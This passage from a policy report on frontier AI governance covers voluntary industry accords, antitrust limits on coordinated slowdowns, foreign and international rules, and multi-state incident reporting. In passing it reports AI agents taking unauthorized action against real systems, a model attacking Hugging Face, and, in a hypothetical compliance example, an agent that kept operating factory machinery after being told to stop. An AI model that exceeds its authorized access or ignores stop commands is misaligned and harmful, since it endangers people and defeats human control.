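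An unpublished framework is of little use as a common commitment, because competitors can't be sure they are following the same rules and outsiders can't tell when a company breaks one.

The White House accord of September 29 is public but brief. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Each company should:

- monitor what its models can do during training and deployment;
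- give an internal team the power to verify its safety work;
- submit to an independent external auditor;
- appoint a committee of its board to oversee the process.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the leading developers, points out in *Incumbent Advantage* that the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It also says that every signatory already does everything on the list, which is probably overstated. Developers do commission outside tests of their models, but they less often have auditors check their own conduct.

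After the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other firms announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a voluntary safety initiative. They were responding partly to a debate about open-weight models, because Hugging Face had reportedly defended itself with one it ran on its own machines. *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that the breach should end the illusion that such initiatives can replace government oversight. The alliance does not appear to have published any results.

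OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a more ambitious plan, which is to create a standards body. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made, according to 李's Chinese summary of a report by the news site The Information (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

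If the AI authority works, it could supply the auditing standard that Illinois lacks. But FINRA is powerful because federal law requires most brokers to join it, and without a similar law a developer could leave the AI authority whenever its rules became inconvenient. The authority's founders had wanted to build the system with the government. According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

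The newest set of commitments is the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace on December 4 to executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other firms. Under one principle, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

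### Proposals to slow down together

On September 3, 2026, five legislators who sponsored the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to coordinate on the speed of development, which no state law regulates. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that third parties could verify. They wanted the laboratories to cooperate until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

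The statement leaves the companies to decide how to measure either kind of progress, how much to slow down and what would happen to a company that cheated. The legislators stressed that the framework would not replace legislation. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Nine days later, Dario Amodei published the more detailed *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to start by accepting embedded evaluators, which each company could do on its own. Next, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how this might work. If a model could break into software without human help at a certain rate, it would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could continue. Companies might also limit the computing power they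 use for training or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei's last step was an agreement that included non-democratic governments, with international inspections.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed the call. Musk also suggested that rivals test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong reasons of their own to develop AI at a safe pace.

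| Arrangement | Participants | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | In use since 2025; the Forum is the main source on results |
| Seoul commitments | Signatories of 2024 | Twelve frameworks published and six missing at the 2025 count |
| White House framework | Selected developers | Final version shown to companies in August; not published |
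| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and others | Announced; no published results known |
| White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Signed September 29; no legal force |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027; launch not confirmed |
| Dumfries House Principles | Companies at the royal meetings | Launched December 4; no regulatory force |
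| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework | All frontier laboratories, if they agree | Proposed; no public sign of adoption |

### Why a joint slowdown is legally riskier

Suppose three developers each plan to release a new model in March. One discovers a prompt that makes models explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and sends it to the other two. All three can fix their models and still compete for customers in March. If they instead agree not to release a model before September, customers wait six months for a better product, and no developer has to worry that a rival will get ahead. The agreement removes the competition that antitrust law protects, even if all three spend the six months on safety.

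Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It does not stop a company from deciding on its own to delay a model. If a court finds an agreement, it must then choose a standard for judging it, and the law firm Holland & Knight considers that choice decisive for any agreement between companies to pace AI development.

Courts condemn some agreements per se, meaning without examining their effect on the market. Price fixing is the classic example, but the rule also covers agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. AI companies would want the rule of reason, because under the per se rule they could not defend a pact by pointing to its benefits.

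An agreement to slow down looks like a restriction on output if better models are the industry's product, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against trial lawyers who had boycotted work for poor defendants to get higher fees, even though better pay might have improved their clients' representation.

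The companies' best reply is that a delay can be part of a legitimate project. Under the *ancillary restraints* doctrine, a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a lawful collaboration is not automatically illegal. If developers set up a joint safety test that takes a month, an agreement to wait for the results might qualify. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe actually increase output. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* contrasts his view with that of John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies limited their options by talking about slowing down when they could have proposed to develop safety protocols together and let any delay follow from that.

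Bergmayer's advice is sensible, but it helps least with the proposals that would slow development most, such as a shared cap on training compute, which is hard to describe as a by-product of testing.

Common standards can also cause legal trouble by being too weak. The European Commission fined car manufacturers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agreed not to exceed a shared safety standard could face a similar charge.

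Sharing commercial information is also risky, because rivals that exchange their release dates or training budgets can coordinate without signing an agreement. Even a security project can harm competition if it shuts others out. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an April 2026 analysis arguing that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a security consortium, might violate the Sherman Act because only its members got access to the company's Mythos model.

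### Existing guidance and the proposed exemptions

The most useful official guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agencies said companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by properly sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it. They distinguished this from information about prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a good model for sharing jailbreaks and incident reports, but not for discussing release dates or the pace of development.

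Companies used to have broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for collaborations that the FTC and the Justice Department would normally leave alone. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The two agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but according to AI Central they had not issued one by the summer.

Congress has also passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the antitrust risk of joint research and of developing standards. Holland & Knight thinks the Act offers only partial protection. The Act fits a joint safety laboratory much better than a promise to do less research.

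Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. By October 7, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Antitrust officials have been skeptical of an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the leading companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, takes a similar view but has offered to meet any frontier laboratory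 with a specific concern. His department was considering new guidance in September.

A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. The Forum's members could request one for a joint testing program, for example. But the letter covers only the department's own intentions. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Only Congress can create a new exemption that would block those lawsuits.

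In September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the complaint relies largely on the public endorsements of September 12. The plaintiffs will need more evidence than these endorsements, since chief executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything. They also point to a July statement signed by senior staff at several laboratories, and they may ask for the companies' internal messages if the case goes forward.

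### Would coordination make AI safer?

Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause and the case for a joint slowdown both rest on the argument that a company loses ground to its rivals if it stops alone. The July statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Each developer might prefer that all of them slow down but keep racing because it can't trust the others to stop, so the legislators want third parties to verify the pact.

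OpenAI has shown that a company can sometimes resist the pressure without a pact requiring it to. It paused some training and work on its Astra model after the Hugging Face breach, and at the end of September it canceled the release of a newer model over safety concerns. But it acted only after a public failure, and by then it had already released Astra.

Zuckerberg argues that companies have to fix dangerous products anyway, because customers won't buy them. This is fairly convincing for dangers that customers experience themselves, but less so for harm to outsiders. For example, a model that OpenAI had not yet sold to anyone attacked Hugging Face.

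Critics of coordination fear a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building one. The leading companies would gain from a slowdown because they could spend less on training while keeping their lead. Safety rules can also favor them. A company that helps set the test for a dangerous capability also influences when its competitors may release their models, and a small developer may struggle to pay for an auditor and a verification team. The accord's signatories wrote that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". Doing so would extend practices designed by the largest companies to everyone else.

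The planned standards authority faces the same suspicion, although its first round of evaluations would probably exclude Meta and many open-source developers. Leaving them out would spare them the cost, but it would also weaken any limit on the companies it covers. An agreement without Chinese developers has the same weakness on a larger scale. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the American proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

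Public Citizen worries that voluntary pacts give legislators an excuse to do nothing. It wants mandatory testing, audits and incident reports, and regulators with the power to withdraw dangerous systems. So far, though, legislators have often based laws on voluntary practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the bills that became law mirrored what the industry already did, while the most demanding ones failed. Commitments like those in the accord may therefore matter most for their influence on later laws, and legislators who copy them will leave the same gaps unless they add requirements of their own.

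## What do other countries and international bodies require?

South Korea and China have binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, but most other governments outside the United States and the EU only ask developers to take precautions. Japan and the UK rely mainly on cooperation with companies. The G7 countries have a voluntary reporting scheme for developers, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents.

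### How common binding duties are

The survey by Schwab and colleagues covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, bills, official guidance and national strategies. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

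The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and many of the binding ones apply to platforms, courts or other users of AI rather than to model developers.

Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding. According to the survey's abstract, none of the binding provisions outside the EU apply to model developers, but its detailed results also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. So at most two of the twenty jurisdictions legally require developers to evaluate their models.

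Binding duties to report incidents are just as rare. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although France and Germany are bound by the EU's. The survey found nine provisions that ask or require model providers to report serious incidents or prepare to do so. Three are binding and in force, all of them EU law. No jurisdiction has a binding duty to report near misses.

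These counts are based on legal texts, so they don't measure whether companies comply or officials act on reports. The EU also does well partly because the researchers drew on its AI Act when deciding what to look for. But that can't explain why so few of the provisions they found elsewhere are binding.

India's 2025 guidelines take a different approach. They propose a national AI incident database to which companies could report without risking a penalty, much like the confidential reporting system for American pilots. The database did not exist when Schwab and colleagues did their research, so nobody can yet tell whether AI companies would use it.

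### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the act as having three parts: transparency duties, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for *high-impact* systems in sensitive fields.

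The transparency duties apply to many ordinary products. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a company that fails to give advance notice risks a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while the government can order a company to correct missing labels. California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is about fifty times as high as the maximum fine for failing to give notice.

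South Korea's safety requirements cover *high-performance* AI. Cooley (2026) reports a threshold of 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, essentially the same as the American figure. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is automatically a frontier model in California, but its developer could argue in South Korea that it isn't risky enough to qualify. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the compute threshold would probably leave only a very small number of models subject to the rules.

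Developers of these models must assess and manage risks throughout a model's life. Unlike the American state laws, South Korea's act doesn't single out weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Schwab and colleagues classify its risk categories as broader, including public health, financial stability and critical infrastructure. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a local agent, and the science ministry can investigate suspected violations.

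Operators of high-impact systems have separate duties, which depend on how a company uses AI rather than how it trained the model. They must explain the system's results, plan how to protect users and make sure a person can intervene. In January 2026 the government said that no service in the country yet qualified as high-impact.

The act itself does not set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The ministry has proposed one in a draft notice, which the law firm Baker Botts summarizes. A developer of high-performance AI would have to report on its safety measures:

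- within three months of confirmation, apparently meaning confirmation that its system is covered;
- within one month of a material change or a new risk;
- within seven days of a serious incident;
- every year after that.

Seven days is shorter than California's deadline and longer than New York's. The notice was still out for consultation in summer 2026, and the ministry does not appear to have announced a final version. Until it does, the closest thing to a reporting rule is voluntary guidance from the financial regulator, which asks financial companies to report an AI incident immediately if it could grow into a systemic risk. Unlike SB 53, the guidance also covers potential incidents, but it does not apply to model developers.

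Companies also have time to adjust before the government fines them. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported in September 2025 that officials planned to begin with a period of guidance. The ministry later promised that this period would last at least a year, so fines are unlikely before late January 2027.

### China

China's most important rule for developers is stricter than anything in the American state laws, but it addresses different risks. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers of models that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must register them and pass a security assessment before release. A provider has to show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and is reliable (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier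 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Unlike California's officials, Chinese regulators can therefore block a model's release.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems. The assessment was not designed to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public, so they apparently would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

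China's voluntary guidance goes further than its binding rules. In September 2025, a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team updated the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks. The standards committee has also issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and advise companies to monitor models' inputs and outputs in real time.

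Developers still have to report some incidents, mainly under general cybersecurity law. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than any in the American laws. The rules probably cover a major break-in by AI agents, but may not cover a model that deceives its developer without damaging a network or exposing data. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness in other countries that use existing reporting systems for AI, because systems built for data breaches don't cover other kinds of incidents.

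In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also made a voluntary pledge to test models before release and throughout their use. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require such tests and to make developers of frontier models adopt safety frameworks with danger thresholds. That would bring China's rules closer to SB 53.

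### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use of the technology. It calls on companies to cooperate with the government but sets no fines. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rule aimed at general-purpose models.

Japan's government gets more influence from what it buys. Its 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to complete check sheets on testing, and agencies to verify a system before release and again after a major update. Public bodies must report AI incidents to another part of the government. Companies that do not sell to the state are formally free to ignore these requirements, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". If so, counting binding laws understates Japan's control over companies that depend on good relations with its ministries.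 American developers might not feel the same pressure.

The UK has no general AI law either. Schwab and colleagues found sixteen British documents on the subject, only two of which are binding, and both cover particular sectors. The AI Security Institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit and can't order them to change anything. Even so, in July 2026 it published an account that no reporting law required, describing nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people.

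| Country | Binding rules for model developers | Voluntary measures | Incident reports from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Risk assessment and management for high-performance AI; notices and labels for generative AI | Guidelines for financial companies | Seven-day deadline proposed |
| China | Registration and security assessment before public release | Safety framework, emergency guidelines, company pledges | Required for serious cybersecurity incidents |
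| Japan | None specific to general-purpose models | Ministry guidance; testing rules for government suppliers | No general duty |
| United Kingdom | None specific to general-purpose models | Testing by the AI Security Institute | No general duty |

### The G7's questionnaire

The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, covers AI systems in general. Schwab and colleagues found that it gives signatories no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose models. The most relevant international scheme is therefore a voluntary code of conduct for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", which the G7 countries agreed on in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a reporting framework through which developers can describe how they follow the code.

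The questionnaire has seven sections. It asks how an organization:

- identifies and evaluates risks;
- manages those risks and protects its systems;
- informs the public about what its systems can and can't do;
- governs itself and handles incidents;
- helps people recognize AI-generated content;
- invests in safety research;
- uses AI to benefit society.

The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations had responded by the time of its first review in September 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology companies. Meta and xAI had not responded. The review found that the organizations used a wide range of methods to test for risks, and that watermarks and similar tools for identifying AI-generated content were less common outside the largest companies.

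The questionnaire covers some subjects that SB 53 leaves out, such as content labels. But organizations describe their practices in their own words and face no penalty for answering vaguely or not taking part. A developer that already publishes a framework in California may therefore disclose little new information. The answers are more useful when they come from companies that no transparency law covers. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' survey support the Hiroshima Process, so governments could also use the questionnaire as a common starting point if they later make disclosure compulsory.

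### A common format for incident reports

In February 2025 the OECD also proposed a common format for AI incident reports, with 29 items covering subjects such as the system, the harm and the people affected. The format does not require anyone to report. It is meant to let countries with different rules record incidents in a comparable way.

Such a format could help with a problem Schwab and colleagues found in every jurisdiction they studied. Each reporting rule requires one company or public body to report on its own systems, and no authority is responsible for combining the reports. If the same flaw caused minor harm through five companies' models in five countries, each regulator might see a single case that looked unimportant.

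The available international counts are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on news coverage and are likely to miss incidents that companies don't disclose. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the OECD's monitor shows an even sharper rise. Some of the increase may reflect greater attention from journalists.

### The channel between the United States and China

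President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House announced the channel on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China confirmed both the next day in nearly identical language, but kept the term AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

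Neither statement defines an incident. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

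Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). China said the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). As of early December, there appears to be no public evidence that the channel is operating or that either government has used it.

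Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed somewhat about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the servers had been in China, the attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test, but probably not Chan's.

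Triolo also pointed out that a government can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of, so both countries would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents at home. China at least has deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The United States has only the state laws, and California officials concluded that theirs did not cover the Hugging Face breach. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese server in the same way, the US government could learn of the attack from the Chinese government.

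## Can one compliance program satisfy California, New York, Illinois and the EU?

A large developer can meet most of the three states' requirements with one framework, one system card and one incident procedure. It still has to file separately with each state, because none accepts a report sent to another. The EU's duties overlap with the states' but go further, so a company that has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also needs a fuller, mostly confidential set of documents for the AI Office.

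### What the states accept in place of their own filings

All three states let a developer publish its transparency report inside a larger document, such as a system card. The required contents match, so one system card can serve all three. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form, to make claims about a model easier to verify. The Illinois act doesn't define the format, so a company that publishes its system cards only as PDFs might be wise to add a structured version.

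The states also let developers meet incident-reporting requirements by following federal ones. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent" to California's, or stricter. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it will follow the designated document, doing so satisfies California's incident-reporting section, and failing to do so violates SB 53. Because guidance documents qualify, a developer could make voluntary federal advice enforceable by California, at least until the developer withdraws its declaration.

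The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) calls this a potential safe harbor. It is narrow because a developer that uses it still needs a framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk. Newsom seems to have expected that it would not be enough. In his signing message, which the firm quotes, he wrote that if Congress adopted national standards at least as protective as California's, "subsequent action will be necessary to provide alignment between policy frameworks".

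New York copied the shortcut, but it saves developers less work there because they must send DFS a copy of any incident report that the federal rule requires, at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities. Illinois offers more, since a developer that follows a designated federal rule can count as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets the federal standards. But the Illinois shortcut is harder to use because the federal rule must also require independent audits substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Morrison Foerster notes that the other two laws don't have this condition.

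Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours but did not require audits. California and New York could designate the law, but Illinois could not. A developer that relied on the federal law wherever possible would avoid only the filing to Cal OES. It would still send the federal report, a copy to DFS, and separate reports to two Illinois offices. If the federal deadline were ten days instead, California might still accept it as stricter than its own 15 days, but New York probably would not.

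No state appears to have designated a federal rule by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and states have no obvious rule to designate, because no federal law requires frontier developers to report these incidents.

None of the three acts recognizes filings made in another state or in the EU. Each describes its duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer can't excuse a missing report in New York by pointing to one filed in California. Unlike SB 315, a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would let a developer comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

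### One release and one incident

Suppose a San Francisco company with $5 billion in revenue releases a frontier model on Thursday, February 3, 2028. All four regimes will be fully in force by then if nobody changes them. The company sells the model in the EU and has signed the whole Code of Practice. It would make the following filings before and around the release.

| Filing | When | Recipient | Public? |
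|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Already in place; review every year | Company's website, for all three states | Yes, with redactions |
| Safety framework under the Code | Already in place | AI Office | Summary only, if necessary |
| Disclosure statements | Already filed; renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois | DFS; Illinois emergency management agency | Both states publish a list of filers |
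| Transparency report, usually in a system card | By February 3 | Company's website, for all three states | Yes, with redactions |
| Model report under the Code | By February 3, unless the company gets a short extension | AI Office | Summary only, if necessary |
| Summaries of training data | By February 3 | Company's website: one for the EU, one for California's AB 2013 | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Ready by February 3 | Firms that build on the model; AI Office on request | No |
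| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months by default | Cal OES; DFS; Illinois emergency management agency | No |

At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, March 14, 40 days after the release, the company learns that an agent running on the model kept operating machinery at a customer's factory in Germany after it was commanded to stop. A worker has died. The three states would treat this as a loss of control that caused a death, assuming that an agent's failure to stop on command counts as loss of control. Their definitions do not require the death to happen in the state, or even in the United States. In the EU, it is a serious incident because someone died.

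| Filing | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency notice, if the agent could soon hurt someone else | Wednesday, March 15, 10 a.m. | A suitable police or public safety authority | Depends on that authority's rules |
| Incident report | Friday, March 17, 10 a.m. | DFS; Illinois emergency management agency; Illinois attorney general | No |
| First report under the Code | Friday, March 24 | AI Office and, where appropriate, German authorities | No general duty to publish |
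| Incident report | Wednesday, March 29 | Cal OES | No |
| Updates under the Code | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident | AI Office | No general duty to publish |
| Final report under the Code | Within 60 days of resolving the incident | AI Office | No general duty to publish |

If the accident leads the company to materially change its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Publishing once would satisfy all three states. The company must also hire its Illinois auditor in 2028, then publish the redacted audit report and send it to the two Illinois offices within 30 days of receiving it.

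The American incident reports are almost identical, since four offices in three states would get the same short account of what happened, when, and why it qualifies. The simplest approach is to write one report by Friday morning and send it to all four, although California would allow another twelve days. An early report may contain mistakes, but all three states let developers amend it.

The European report requires much more detail and work. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission wants providers to collect relevant information continuously, even before an incident, because early signs are easily lost or overwritten. A company that keeps such records for the EU will also find it easier to write an accurate report for New York and Illinois within three days.

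### Differences that matter

These regimes don't appear to have conflicting requirements. A company can satisfy all the incident deadlines by meeting the shortest, but once it has told Illinois that it reasonably believes a critical safety incident occurred, it will struggle to argue in California that it hasn't yet "discovered" one. In practice, the shortest deadline therefore tends to apply everywhere.

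The company also needs two tests for deciding what to report, because the states and the EU define incidents differently. Staff who check an event against only one definition will miss some incidents that must be reported under the other.

California and New York require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, but the wording differs slightly in a way that may matter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical in the two states, and a court might treat the two phrases alike. If it didn't, a vague framework that satisfied California could fall short in New York, so a company that wants one document for all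 three states would be safer following New York's wording.

The rules on what becomes public differ more clearly. The summaries of internal-use risk are confidential, and their contents would probably stay secret, but the Illinois auditor must check whether the company submitted them and describe any material failure in a report that the company publishes. If the company had skipped two quarters, the public could learn of it from that report, unless a permitted ground for redaction applied.

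The EU's AI Office receives a signatory's safety framework almost unredacted, while California lets companies remove trade secrets from the version they publish. A company can comply with both rules, but it must keep the two versions consistent and be ready to justify every redaction in the public one.

Regulators can't easily remove the repetition by sharing reports. California's officials may send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", but that phrase most naturally means California's own agencies, and the law doesn't mention other states or foreign regulators. Illinois has a similar rule. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which seems broad enough to include Cal OES and perhaps the AI Office. On a plain reading, New York could therefore warn California about an incident more easily than California could warn New York.

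New York exempts the reports it shares with other governments, but only from its own public records law. Another state or a foreign government that receives a copy may apply its own disclosure rules. A developer therefore has some reason to send four reports itself rather than let governments share one.

Employee protections require smaller adjustments. SB 315's whistleblower section requires the same anonymous internal channel as California's law, but adds the Illinois emergency management agency to the officials safety staff may report concerns to. A company can use one channel for both states but needs a different notice for its Illinois employees. New York's AI law requires neither a channel nor a notice.

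### How companies combine their documents

Lawyers generally advise developers to build on their existing compliance work. Cooley says companies can take a harmonized approach to California and New York if they account for New York's shorter deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations and ownership disclosures. Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing for Illinois to start by listing the materials they wrote for the other two states.

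Companies' practice is harder to observe, partly because the AI Office doesn't publish the frameworks it receives. The available examples suggest two strategies. OpenAI appears to use its Preparedness Framework as both its own safety policy and its legal commitment, since the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on it. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy.

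A single framework could also satisfy both SB 53 and the Code of Practice if it covered the EU's wider range of risks in enough detail. It would be cheaper to maintain, and staff would have only one set of rules to follow. But a promise written to satisfy the AI Office would become enforceable in three American states once the company published it there as part of its framework. With two documents, a company can give the AI Office more detail without letting American prosecutors enforce it.

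Using one framework also means that if a company breaks a promise in it, the attorneys general of all three states could each sue. The maximum penalties total $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one, when New York and Illinois can each seek $3 million. A company could avoid some of this risk by writing a different framework for each state, but critics would soon compare them, and any inconsistency could support a claim that one of them was misleading.

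### How costly is the patchwork?

Industry groups argue that separate state laws impose a heavy burden. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet jointly opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). CCIA also estimates that replacing state AI laws with a federal standard would bring about $600 billion in benefits through 2035.

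That number is an estimate of savings to the federal budget, not of what companies spend on compliance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published it in November 2025. About $561 billion of it, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue. Wagener assumes that without state laws businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax. The estimate depends on these assumptions, which are CCIA's own, and no independent body produced it.

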